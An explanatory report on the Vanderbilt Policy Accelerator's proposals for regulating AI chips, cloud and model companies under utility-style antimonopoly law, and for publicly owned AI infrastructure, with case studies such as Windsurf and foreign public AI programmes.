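# The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator: Antimonopoly Regulation and Public Options for AI

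## The centre, its legal ideas and the AI supply chain

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for Political Economy and Regulation (VPA) is a policy centre at Vanderbilt Law School in Nashville, Tennessee. Its director is Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor and longtime adviser to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. VPA studies how government should regulate or provide services that much of the economy depends on, and artificial intelligence has been one of its main subjects since 2023. VPA starts by asking who owns the chips, data centres and models that other people's AI products need, whereas much AI policy concerns whether AI systems discriminate, mislead or invade privacy. VPA treats the small number of owners as the main problem. It proposes utility-style rules for them, modelled on American railway and telephone law, and publicly owned AI infrastructure alongside private infrastructure.

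### Origins, staff and money

VPA dates from 28 February 2023, when Vanderbilt University announced a $6 million effort in research and education on its *Federal Regulation* news page. A faculty committee had considered ways to strengthen public policy at the university in 2022, and the centre's first project, on the law of networks, platforms and utilities, was "already underway" when the centre was announced, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Announces Creation of The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator*. VPA hosted the third annual conference on the subject in June 2024, according to ExpertFile's *FTC Chair Commends Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Initiative* (2024), so the series probably began in 2022.

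The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA) describes its method as choosing a few topics and taking ideas about them "from infancy to maturity and periphery to centrality". Its first releases on AI illustrate this method. According to VPA's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, on 10 October 2023 it published a law paper on AI and monopoly, a policy brief on the same subject, a paper on building expertise inside government and a poll it had commissioned. An op-ed appeared in Politico the same day, and a month later Sitaraman gave a statement on the AI supply chain to a US Senate forum. Because VPA pays for polling on its own proposals, it is doing advocacy as well as scholarship, and its papers are best read with that in mind. Outside AI, it has published on airline regulation, banking reform and public grocery stores, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Expands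 Leadership Team*. In August 2026 it proposed public pharmacies for New York City, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator* news page.

VPA is small, with seventeen people listed on its staff page in July 2026, including fellows and assistants. Grace May is executive director. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official who joined in 2025, directs work on AI and technology policy. Joel Dodge covers industrial policy, Margaret Mullins covers public options, and Brian Shearer covers competition and regulation. Morgan Ricks, another Vanderbilt law professor, runs the networks project with Sitaraman. Not all of VPA's advisers and fellows share Sitaraman's politics. The advisory committee that Vanderbilt Law School announced in 2025 includes Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the progressive Roosevelt Institute, and Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think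 tank American Compass. According to Vanderbilt Law School, later fellows include Joel Thayer, who also works for the America First Policy Institute.

VPA's founding money came at least partly from the university, through a research programme called Discovery Vanderbilt. Outside money is harder to trace. In December 2023 the philanthropy Omidyar Network announced $30 million for AI projects, and Axios' *Scoop* (2023) named VPA and the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, among the first partners. The two were to develop proposals that included public options for generative AI. Axios gave no amount for VPA. Omidyar Network said the Economic Security Project's political arm would do the work "alongside their partners" at VPA, which leaves it unclear whether VPA received any money directly. The Economic Security Project's tax return for 2024 (*Form 990*) lists a $222,000 grant to Vanderbilt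 University for general support, the largest of its 37 listed grants. Given the partnership, the grant probably went to VPA, but the entry names only the university.

### Public options and utility law

Sitaraman was working on public provision well before VPA existed. In February 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave his law school $92,000 for a conference on the subject. That same year he and the Yale law professor Anne Alstott published a book, *The Public Option*. The Hewlett Foundation, on its *Vanderbilt University* grant page, defines a public option as a good or service that government provides directly and to everyone while private alternatives remain. Government sets the price, which may be zero. The usual examples are public libraries, swimming pools and schools.

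Sitaraman applied the idea to AI in a New York Times op-ed he co-wrote in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but the op-ed gave only a sketch. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, acknowledged that the few early calls for public AI were popular writing "without much analysis".

The second body of ideas is the law of networks, platforms and utilities, or NPU law. These are the rules that American legislatures, courts and agencies first made for industries such as railways, telephones and electricity, where customers often had one supplier or very few. Vanderbilt University counts airlines, broadband, nonbank money and technology platforms among the modern cases. The main tools are:

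- structural separation, a ban on a company in one layer of an industry also owning businesses in another;
- neutrality rules, which oblige a provider to serve similar customers on similar terms, its own businesses included;
- interoperability rules, which make competing systems work together;
- regulation of prices and service.

Much of this law fell out of use during the deregulation of the late twentieth century. In 2022 Sitaraman, Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand published *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, which Vanderbilt Law School called the field's first casebook in 25 years.

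Lawyers call most of these rules *ex ante* because they shape a market before harm occurs. Antitrust enforcement is mostly *ex post*, since an agency or a rival goes to court after a company has misbehaved. Antitrust agencies do, however, also review mergers before they close. Suppose a railway also owns a coal mine and charges competing mines more for freight. Under an ex post regime, the competing mines sue and may win years later. An ex ante law would forbid the railway to own the mine, or require equal freight rates from the start. Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep antitrust but think it is too slow and piecemeal for AI. They use "antimonopoly" for all policies against the harms of monopoly and oligopoly, including antitrust.

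### Why a market might have room for only one company

Narechania brought an economic argument to the partnership. In "Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly", a 2022 article in the *Iowa Law Review*, he argued that some machine-learning markets tend towards natural monopoly, even under a narrow economic definition of the term. An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can meet the whole demand at a lower total cost than two or more companies could. This usually happens when the fixed cost, which a company pays once, is high and the marginal cost, which it pays for each further unit, is low. With fixed cost *F*, marginal cost *c* and output *q*, the average cost of a unit is *F/q + c*, which falls as *q* grows.

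Take invented numbers. Training a model costs $1 billion, answering a query costs 0.2 cents, and customers want 500 billion queries a year.

| Companies of equal size | Queries each | Cost to each company | Cost per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 billion | $2 billion | 0.4 cents |
| 2 | 250 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.6 cents |
| 4 | 125 billion | $1.25 billion | 1.0 cent |

Four companies each train a model when one model could do the work. A newcomer that wins a tenth of the market fares even worse, because it must charge 2.2 cents to break even, while the incumbent with the other nine tenths needs to charge only about 0.42 cents. The newcomer may therefore never enter, and without a rival the incumbent can charge well above its cost. These conditions are the classic case for regulating a utility's prices instead of relying on competition.

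The result holds only if fixed costs stay large relative to demand. If customers wanted ten times as many queries and training still cost $1 billion, a single company would spend 0.22 cents per query, while two companies would each spend 0.24 cents. That gap is small enough for competition to survive. Rapid growth in AI use therefore weakens the argument unless the cost of training a competitive model grows at a similar pace.

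Narechania's article also describes an advantage for early entrants that does not depend on training costs. The first model on the market that keeps learning from its users collects data from real customers, which improves its answers and attracts more customers, who supply more data, so a later entrant may never catch up. This applies less to a model trained once on text anyone can download. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models are likely to emerge for each type of use, which is a looser claim than strict monopoly.

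### One query, from application to chip

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain, or AI stack, into four layers: applications, models, cloud computing and chips. Their own example is a person who asks ChatGPT for a joke about AI. (One of them tried it and reported that the joke was not funny.)

ChatGPT is the application, the part the person sees. This layer looks competitive because new products appear constantly, but its companies differ in how much they control. OpenAI owns both ChatGPT and the model behind it. Other developers, such as makers of patent-drafting tools, rent a model from a company like OpenAI. A third group builds on models that anyone can download. Building an application is fairly cheap, but answering millions of queries is expensive.

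The application passes the request to a model, which in 2024 was GPT-4. GPT-4 is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt or build on. It is a statistical model of which pieces of text tend to follow others. For example, "and Jill" is more likely than "and Heather" to follow "Jack". Outside developers can use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers, so OpenAI sets the terms. Meta's Llama models, by contrast, are free to download, although the 2024 licence requires Meta's approval for products with more than 700 million users.

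Companies need data and a great deal of computing power to enter the model layer. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early model, on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and each training run reportedly cost $10 million to $12 million. Meta used $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one version of Llama. Some text is free to collect, but Reddit and other sites have begun to charge for theirs. Google paid $2.1 billion for the fitness-tracker company Fitbit partly to obtain health data.

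GPT-4 ran in data centres belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out processors, storage and network connections. Narechania and Sitaraman reported that Amazon Web Services held between 30 and 40 percent of the cloud market, Azure close to 20 percent and Google Cloud less. They attributed this concentration partly to the cost of building data centres and partly to the cost of switching providers. Customers who switch may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pay "egress fees" to take their own data out, and some businesses said that a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to move. Programmers also learn the largest systems first and write for them, which draws in more customers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reached a similar view in October 2023, reporting clear signs that the cloud market was not working well.

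The calculations run on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many small calculations at once. This part of the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designed between 80 and 95 percent of the GPUs used for AI, according to differing press reports in 2023. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. In 2022 it had 58.5 percent of the contract chip-making market, against 15.8 percent for Samsung, the only other maker of comparably advanced chips. Both need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply, at up to $200 million each. Buying chips at scale is also expensive. By one estimate, Microsoft would have needed more than 20,000 eight-chip servers, at $200,000 each, to offer ChatGPT to every user of its search engine, for a total of over $4 billion.

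The cloud shares are based on analyses from 2021 and 2022, and the chip shares on analyses from 2022 and 2023, so they describe the market in which VPA formed its proposals, not the market of 2026. In September 2025 VPA still named the same three companies as dominant in the cloud market, which it valued at $600 billion, but it was also arguing for cloud regulation.

### Ties between the layers

Market shares within each layer also leave out the links between layers. Google has its own chips, cloud, data, models and applications, so it can handle a query to its Gemini chatbot entirely within its own stack. Microsoft reached a similar position largely by investing a very large sum in OpenAI. It also supplied the computing OpenAI used to develop its models, then built those models into Bing and Microsoft Office. A start-up that sold a writing assistant based on GPT-4 was paying OpenAI for the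 model, indirectly paying Microsoft for the cloud, and competing with Microsoft's own word processor. Microsoft's share of the cloud market, near 20 percent, is a poor measure of its power over such a company.

Vertical integration can also reduce concentration. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all began designing their own AI chips, partly to control more of the stack. Narechania and Sitaraman note that many of these chips are specialised and less flexible than Nvidia's GPUs. The chips are still a plausible threat to Nvidia's dominance, because the companies designing them are among the few rich enough to challenge it. If they succeed, the chip layer will have more competitors, but the same companies will own more layers of the stack.

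## Rules for private AI companies: the antimonopoly approach

VPA's case for regulating private AI companies comes mainly from the article by Narechania and Sitaraman, which VPA released as a draft in October 2023 and the *Yale Law & Policy Review* published in 2024. They argue that the owners of chips, clouds and models can exploit the businesses that depend on them. VPA turned parts of the argument into sample bills in 2025 and 2026.

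### The harms of an AI oligopoly

Most of the harms Narechania and Sitaraman expect are familiar from railways, operating systems and online shopping. The simplest is high prices. They put Amazon Web Services' margins at about 30 percent and cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's estimate that the top fifty public software companies could add $100 billion to their market value by running their own servers. A dominant supplier can also choose whom to serve when supply is short. TSMC prioritized Apple over other customers during a chip shortage, and Apple reportedly reserved all of TSMC's capacity for what were then the most advanced chips.

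A company that sells to its own competitors can also charge them more than it charges its own product team, or give its own team new models first. It can copy their products, as several software companies have accused AWS of doing. Venture capitalists speak of a "kill zone" around large platforms, where they will not fund start-ups because the platform would probably crush them. Microsoft threatened to cut off search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data to train AI.

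Narechania and Sitaraman also expect harm outside the market. If most hospitals used one diagnostic model, a flaw in it could cause the same misdiagnosis at all of them. An outage at one cloud company could stop dozens of AI products. A few very rich companies could also gain more influence over politics.

The evidence is better for the cloud than for models, because the complaints about AWS concern things it had reportedly done, while most of the examples about models were predictions as of 2024.

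### Why they would not wait for antitrust

Narechania and Sitaraman use the Collingridge dilemma to answer the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. The dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, is that lawmakers know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they understand it, the industry is powerful enough to block them. Narechania and Sitaraman think AI partly escapes this dilemma because the high costs and small number of suppliers behind AI products change more slowly than the products themselves.

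Cloud market shares are still close to those in the 2024 article. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Amazon 29 percent of the market, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. The market for AI models has been much less stable.

Antitrust law already covers some of the conduct the paper warns about, but the Supreme Court has made three kinds of case hard to win. The first is predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive out a rival, then raises its prices. Since *Brooke Group* (1993), the plaintiff must also show that the company was likely to recoup its losses. A start-up suing a cloud company would therefore have to argue about future prices in a market that might change a lot before the trial.

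In a price squeeze, a company charges its competitors so much for an input that they cannot match its retail price. A model provider would do this if it charged outside developers $12 per user each month and sold its own application for $10. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers accused AT&T of doing this with the lines they rented from it. The Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them, and so no duty to set prices that let them profit.

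The essential-facilities doctrine would require a monopolist to share something that competitors need and cannot reasonably duplicate. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine, but warned that forced sharing could discourage investment.

Even a strong case binds only the company being sued, and the businesses best placed to sue may depend on that company for computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman concede, however, that rules set in advance can go wrong, for instance by making it harder for new companies to enter the market.

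### Separation, neutrality and interoperability

The historical model for structural separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman would use it mainly to separate the cloud from models and applications. They would not yet separate chips from the cloud, because designing the two together may have technical benefits. Separation is the easiest of the three rules to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business.

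A neutrality rule would let a company keep both businesses. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 imposed neutrality duties on railways, and the Communications Act of 1934 imposed them on telephone companies. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such duties for chips while chips are scarce, and for cloud computing, commercial data collections and models. Neutrality is harder to enforce because a regulator has to compare prices and service across many customers, and customers who notice unfair treatment may be afraid to report a supplier they need.

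A company that must charge equal prices can still charge everyone too much. When its own division pays the high price, the money stays within the company. Regulators in some utility industries therefore set the rates themselves and allow a reasonable return on investment. VPA's sample bills do not do this, even though Narechania argues that parts of machine learning tend towards natural monopoly.

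Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required telephone companies to connect their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Similar rules could require cloud companies to support a common API. For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. Enforcement depends on a capable agency because someone has to write the technical standards and keep them current.

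### A sample bill for the cloud

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts all three rules into a sample bill, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act. A company that rents out computing infrastructure, or platforms for building software, would have twelve months to give up any business that sells AI models, AI applications or finished online software. Google would have to separate its cloud from Gemini, and Microsoft to separate Azure from Copilot and its online Office products. The separated companies could not share directors or staff. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts.

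The bill is less clear about investments. It would also ban a "beneficial interest" in an AI business, which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions, so a purely passive stake might be legal. This matters because Ramzanali counts Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's nearly $14 billion investment in OpenAI among the conflicts of interest he wants to address.

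The bill sets no minimum company size, so a small cloud company that also sold a model would have to split up. Meta's data centres would be exempt as long as Meta used them only for itself.

The proposed neutrality rules would ban volume discounts, egress fees and the use of customers' private information to compete with them. They would also ban free trials and cloud credits, which would take free computing away from new companies as well as established ones. Under the interoperability rules, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish a yearly list of products that must work across clouds. Compiling it would be a large job, since AWS alone advertises 356 products.

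Federal agencies and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and injured companies could sue for three times their losses. Courts would still decide disputes, but a plaintiff would not have to prove that the defendant was a monopolist. The law's national security sections would restrict foreign ownership and require identity checks on foreign customers.

### A sample bill for models

*AI Neutrality* (2026), by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposed a narrower rule for foundation models. The rule is based on net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not favour some internet traffic over other traffic. The Federal Communications Commission adopted and repealed net neutrality rules several times, and in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected its legal basis for them. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer that Congress pass a new law, partly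 because they expect companies to challenge any rule an agency made under existing law.

The paper's sample text forbids "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, a phrase adapted from the 1934 Communications Act. The ban covers prices, access, speed, limits on the number of requests, reliability and the versions of a model available to a customer. The provider's own products count as customers, as do companies it has invested in. OpenAI, for example, could not favour Harvey, a legal start-up that its investment fund has backed.

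Providers also could not charge customers for switching models, or use private information from an application to compete with it. They would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could still sell faster or more expensive tiers but would have to treat customers within a tier alike, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*.

The draft's scope needs more work. It defines a foundation model as almost any AI component that produces outputs from inputs, and it sets no threshold for size or market share, so read literally it could cover a small company that sells a spam filter. The draft also leaves Congress to choose who would enforce it.

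### The Windsurf case

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps people write code. Windsurf offered models from several developers, and its default was a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the start-up's direct access to Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users moved to competing products.

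Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf as the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI and also cited limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Ramzanali and Rajan point to another incentive: Anthropic was selling its own coding tool, Claude Code. Kaplan did not mention this in his explanation.

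An antitrust suit would probably have failed. Anthropic had only about a third of the market, and under *linkLine* and *Trinko* even a monopolist has little duty to supply its competitors.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe their neutrality rule would have preserved Windsurf's access. That is plausible because the sample bill has no exception for customers that a rival might buy. Anthropic could still have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to its other customers. A real shortage of computing power might also have justified a cut, as long as the cut also applied to Claude Code. A court would have had to settle both points.

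The cloud bill's separation rule would not have helped, since it applies to companies that sell cloud computing. A ban on model companies owning applications would have left Anthropic with no coding tool to protect and barred OpenAI from buying Windsurf, but neither bill includes one. A common API would have made it easier to switch models, but Windsurf already offered others, and the users who left presumably wanted Claude.

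The OpenAI deal later collapsed, partly because Windsurf worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and the coding company Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered Claude again. The case is good evidence that a model provider can disrupt a customer's business within days, but weaker evidence of lasting harm.

### Refusing customers on safety grounds

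A model provider may need to refuse a customer who wants to commit fraud or build a weapon. Ramzanali and Rajan's paper calls for exceptions for illegal activity, misuse and security risks, but the sample bill does not clearly provide them. Under its list of exceptions, nothing in the section shall "require" a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees providers from a duty to prevent misuse, when the purpose was presumably to let them prevent it. Changing the opening of that clause to "prohibit a provider from acting to" would fix the problem.

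Under the bill as drafted, a provider that refused a customer would have to rely on the words "unreasonable" and "similarly situated", which would probably protect it if the customer were a known criminal. Harder cases are lawful but risky uses and powerful new models that the developer wants to release only to vetted customers. The bill lists "version availability" among the practices it covers, so a rejected customer could challenge a limited release. A provider could also use safety as a pretext for excluding a competitor. Published criteria that applied equally to the provider's own products would reduce both risks.

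### How much power do model companies have?

The need for a neutrality rule depends partly on whether customers have alternatives. The investment firm Menlo Ventures has estimated model developers' shares of business use or spending since 2023. The figures below come from its 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024); the press release *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, published in The National Law Review (2025); and Ramzanali and Rajan's paper.

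| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 50% | 12% |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% |

These numbers call for some caution because Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out, and its mid-2025 survey covered only 150 people. Another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, still had OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of spending. Both investors found that Anthropic was gaining quickly, so its gains are probably real even if the ranking is uncertain.

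Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power briefly, perhaps for a few months after releasing a new model. They argue that small leads can compound, and that a model able to improve itself could make a lead permanent. But OpenAI's lead did not compound, and the argument about self-improvement is a forecast. Their stronger point is that the market stayed concentrated as the leader changed. With Google's 21 percent, the top three had 88 percent in late 2025. Customers could choose among three large suppliers, all of which also sold their own applications.

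They cite Narechania and others, including a 2024 study from the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, for the claim that this market has features of a natural monopoly. The 2025 market shares look more like an oligopoly. High fixed costs may keep the number of companies small, but they had not reduced it to one by then.

The paper also overstates the size of the market. It says businesses spent $37 billion on access to foundation models in 2025, citing Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. In that report, $37 billion is the total for all generative AI, including $19 billion for applications, so spending on model access was less than half the stated figure. A footnote in the paper gives $8.4 billion for model APIs earlier in 2025. The overstatement adds little to VPA's case, since Ramzanali and Rajan already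 call the market small and stress how many other businesses depend on it.

### Open models as an alternative

Customers can also avoid a gatekeeper by using an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf from a model that Windsurf already had. Narechania and Sitaraman nevertheless have four doubts about relying on open models:

- "Open" covers a wide range of terms, and some licences restrict large competitors.
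- Open models still need chips and cloud computing, where a few companies dominate.
- Those companies can favour their own models or copy open ones. Amazon, for example, built a competing service based on the open-source database MongoDB.
- Large companies can use openness to strengthen their own position, as Google did with Android.

They also cite Linux's small share of desktop computers as a sign that open software struggles against integrated companies. That example is selective because Linux is very successful on servers.

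Business spending supports their doubts so far. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) found that spending was consolidating around a few closed models. In mid-2025, Meta's Llama had 9 percent of the market in Menlo's survey and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 1 percent. But spending is an incomplete measure, because a free model can hold down prices even if few companies pay for it. Ramzanali and Rajan acknowledge that open models can help competition and that the gap in quality may have narrowed.

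### Would regulation slow innovation?

Critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute favour "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without prior approval. Narechania and Sitaraman think rules for the lower layers of the stack would produce more innovation in the layers above. Their main precedent is the internet, where rules kept transmission separate from applications and required equal treatment. They think those rules helped applications grow.

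This answers only part of the objection, because someone also has to pay for better models and data centres. A company has less reason to build something it must share on equal terms, which was the Supreme Court's concern in *Trinko*. Anthropic's rise also complicates VPA's argument. Anthropic challenged OpenAI's lead with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and a strict separation rule could have prevented those investments. It might have found the money elsewhere, but Amazon and Google were also supplying its computing power.

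## Public options: government as owner, builder and buyer of AI

Regulation leaves private investors to decide what gets built. VPA also proposes that government own and run some AI infrastructure alongside private companies. A public option could hold down private prices, give government a supplier it controls, or meet needs that companies neglect. The computing power it needs depends heavily on which of these purposes it serves.

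### Prices, independence and neglected needs

Suppose a private cloud company charges $10 for computing that costs it $7, close to the 30 percent margin Narechania and Sitaraman gave for Amazon Web Services. If a public cloud sold the same computing for $7, the company would have to cut its price or offer something better. It would face this pressure only while the public cloud had room for customers who switch. A public cloud that could serve only one customer in a hundred would soon be full, and the other customers would still pay $10.

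A cloud that served only government could be much smaller. Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that it would still add competition, because agencies could do work themselves when private offers were poor. They also expect public AI to address problems that companies ignore because nobody will pay for the solution. They note that technology companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, while veterans' benefits have had far less attention. A project on benefits might need good data and staff more than a lot of computing power.

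### Why VPA does not count NAIRR as fully public

Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, want government to build data centres, run its own cloud in them, organise public data for AI training, develop some models and hire many more technical staff. Their list does not include making chips, so government would still buy those.

NAIRR, a pilot run by the National Science Foundation, resembles a public option in that it gives American researchers computing, data and training. Sitaraman and Pascal call it "not truly public" because it depends on the dominant AI companies for computing and other resources. A company can stop contributing, and researchers who learn on its systems may later become its customers. The 2023 bill to make NAIRR permanent left open who would own the machines. It mentioned "public cloud providers", but a public cloud is one that any customer can rent,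 usually from a company such as Amazon.

The objection is fair but somewhat overstated. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) describe NAIRR's resources as mainly private donations, but by their own count private companies provided only 16 of the 36 types of resource, though the count does not show how much computing each type supplied. Much of the rest comes from government-funded laboratories. Ramzanali cites a 2021 proposal from Stanford researchers, who thought NAIRR might have to start with credits for commercial clouds and add publicly funded machines later. On that view, the pilot is an early stage of a public option.

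### The national security case

Sitaraman and Pascal wrote their September 2024 paper against the idea that the United States should rely on a few lightly regulated "national champions" to stay ahead of China. They make four arguments:

- Public AI would produce more innovation and make government less dependent on a few companies.
- It would serve public needs that do not earn a profit.
- It would be more likely to protect rights and democracy, because elected officials would answer for it.
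- If an AI system became extremely dangerous, it would be better for public employees in a secure facility to meet it first.

The argument about dependence is the most convincing. The example given is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk acknowledged withholding the service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, although the US government supported Ukraine. A government that relied on one AI company could face the same problem, and the Windsurf case showed that a model company can cut off a customer within days. Government could also protect itself without public ownership, by keeping a second private supplier or writing contracts that forbid sudden cut-offs.

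The claim about innovation is weaker. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on the textbook point that companies with little competition innovate less, but OpenAI lost its lead among business customers soon afterwards. They admit that government has abused its power, for example by spying on civil rights leaders, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI.

The argument about dangerous systems would be the most expensive to act on, because public employees can be the first to encounter such a system only if government is at least as advanced in AI as the leading companies. A public laboratory a year behind could do useful safety research, but a company would encounter the dangerous system first.

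Some critics, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, say that breaking up American technology companies would help Chinese ones. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that companies serve their shareholders, and that many of the largest depend on China for manufacturing or want to sell there. Other critics defend large companies by pointing to Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T's telephone monopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose regulated profits paid for the research. This is a good answer to people who oppose all regulation, but it does little to support the case for structural separation, since AT&T owned the laboratory, the equipment maker and the network.

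Other critics think public AI would be slow, expensive and redundant. Sitaraman and Pascal respond by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. These examples show that government can move quickly, but Warp Speed mostly paid private companies to develop and make the vaccines, which is closer to procurement than to public ownership. The paper gives no budget for public AI.

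### What other governments have built

Sitaraman and Parek studied nine governments, counting the European Union as one, and sorted their programmes into four models. The table gives an example of each model and its status when they wrote in May 2025.

| Model | Example | Who owns and runs it | State in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsourced provision | IndiaAI | Ten companies own the chips and rent them out at a discount for three years | More than 18,000 GPUs on offer |
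| Networked collaboration | New York's Empire AI | Universities share a cluster that the state helped pay for | First part running since October 2024 |
| State-corporate fusion | United Arab Emirates | Companies with close state ties, such as G42, run data centres | Operating, with Microsoft and Amazon also present |
| Public option | Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure | A government institute rents computing to researchers and companies | Running since 2018, with another upgrade planned |

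The Japanese system comes closest to what VPA wants. Customers buy points, starting at about $1,400 for 1,000, and a research group can buy up to 600,000 a year. At that price, the maximum would cost about $840,000, less than a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-3. Thousands of groups have used the system, but it serves research and small projects, and Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that it is small compared with private infrastructure.

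Publicly funded models have had mixed results. Early reports found the Emirates' Falcon comparable in some respects to models from Google and Meta. Japan's Fugaku-LLM had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 had 175 billion four years earlier. Singapore built its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on top of models from Meta and Google, which is a sensible way to serve a neglected market but leaves Singapore dependent on those companies.

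Sitaraman and Parek prefer public options and university networks to outsourcing, which they think entrenches large companies and leaves government with less expertise. Yet their best sign that public programs can put pressure on private prices comes from India, where the government does not own the chips. Companies bid below the world price to supply IndiaAI, and those companies' other customers may now ask for similar terms. But critics say the low prices encourage companies to offer old chips.

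### What $455 million would buy

The Biden administration requested $455 million for an Energy Department programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Sitaraman and Pascal doubted that this was enough. If all of it were spent on chips, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff, it would buy 11,375 at an assumed price of $40,000 each, or about 18,200 at the 2023 price of $200,000 for an eight-chip server.

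Either number would be valuable to scientists, but both are small by commercial standards. Putting ChatGPT into Microsoft's search engine alone would take an estimated 20,000 servers, which implies 160,000 chips. The gap in spending is even wider. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together expected to make about $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026). At that rate, they would spend $455 million in less than six hours.

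A few hundred million dollars can therefore pay for research that companies neglect. A cloud large enough to hold down prices across the market would cost far more. Matching even 5 percent of those companies' 2026 investment would take $35 billion. The cost of a computing reserve for government's most sensitive work would fall between the two, depending on how much of that work needs the largest models.

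### Buying chips under the Defense Production Act

Congress could appropriate the money for a public cloud. In case it does not, *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024) proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Title III lets the president buy industrial resources that are essential to national defence. To buy chips, the president must first find that they are essential, that the market would not otherwise supply enough of them, and that a purchase under the Act is the most practical and cost-effective solution. Purchases above $50 million also need approval from Congress. The president can waive these conditions in an emergency, or after finding that a shortage would severely harm national defence, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

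Title I would let government get chips before other customers. The Biden administration used the same power during the baby formula shortage of 2022. Dodge admits that putting government first could take scarce chips away from important private uses.

Dodge's legal argument is strongest for a cloud that does defence work. Since 2003 the Act's definition of national defence has covered the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. But Title III covers purchases "for Government use or resale", and it is unclear whether renting computing to start-ups counts as either. He also argues that AI could help to plan wind and solar farms, which fits the Act's stated support for renewable energy but is an indirect reason to buy chips.

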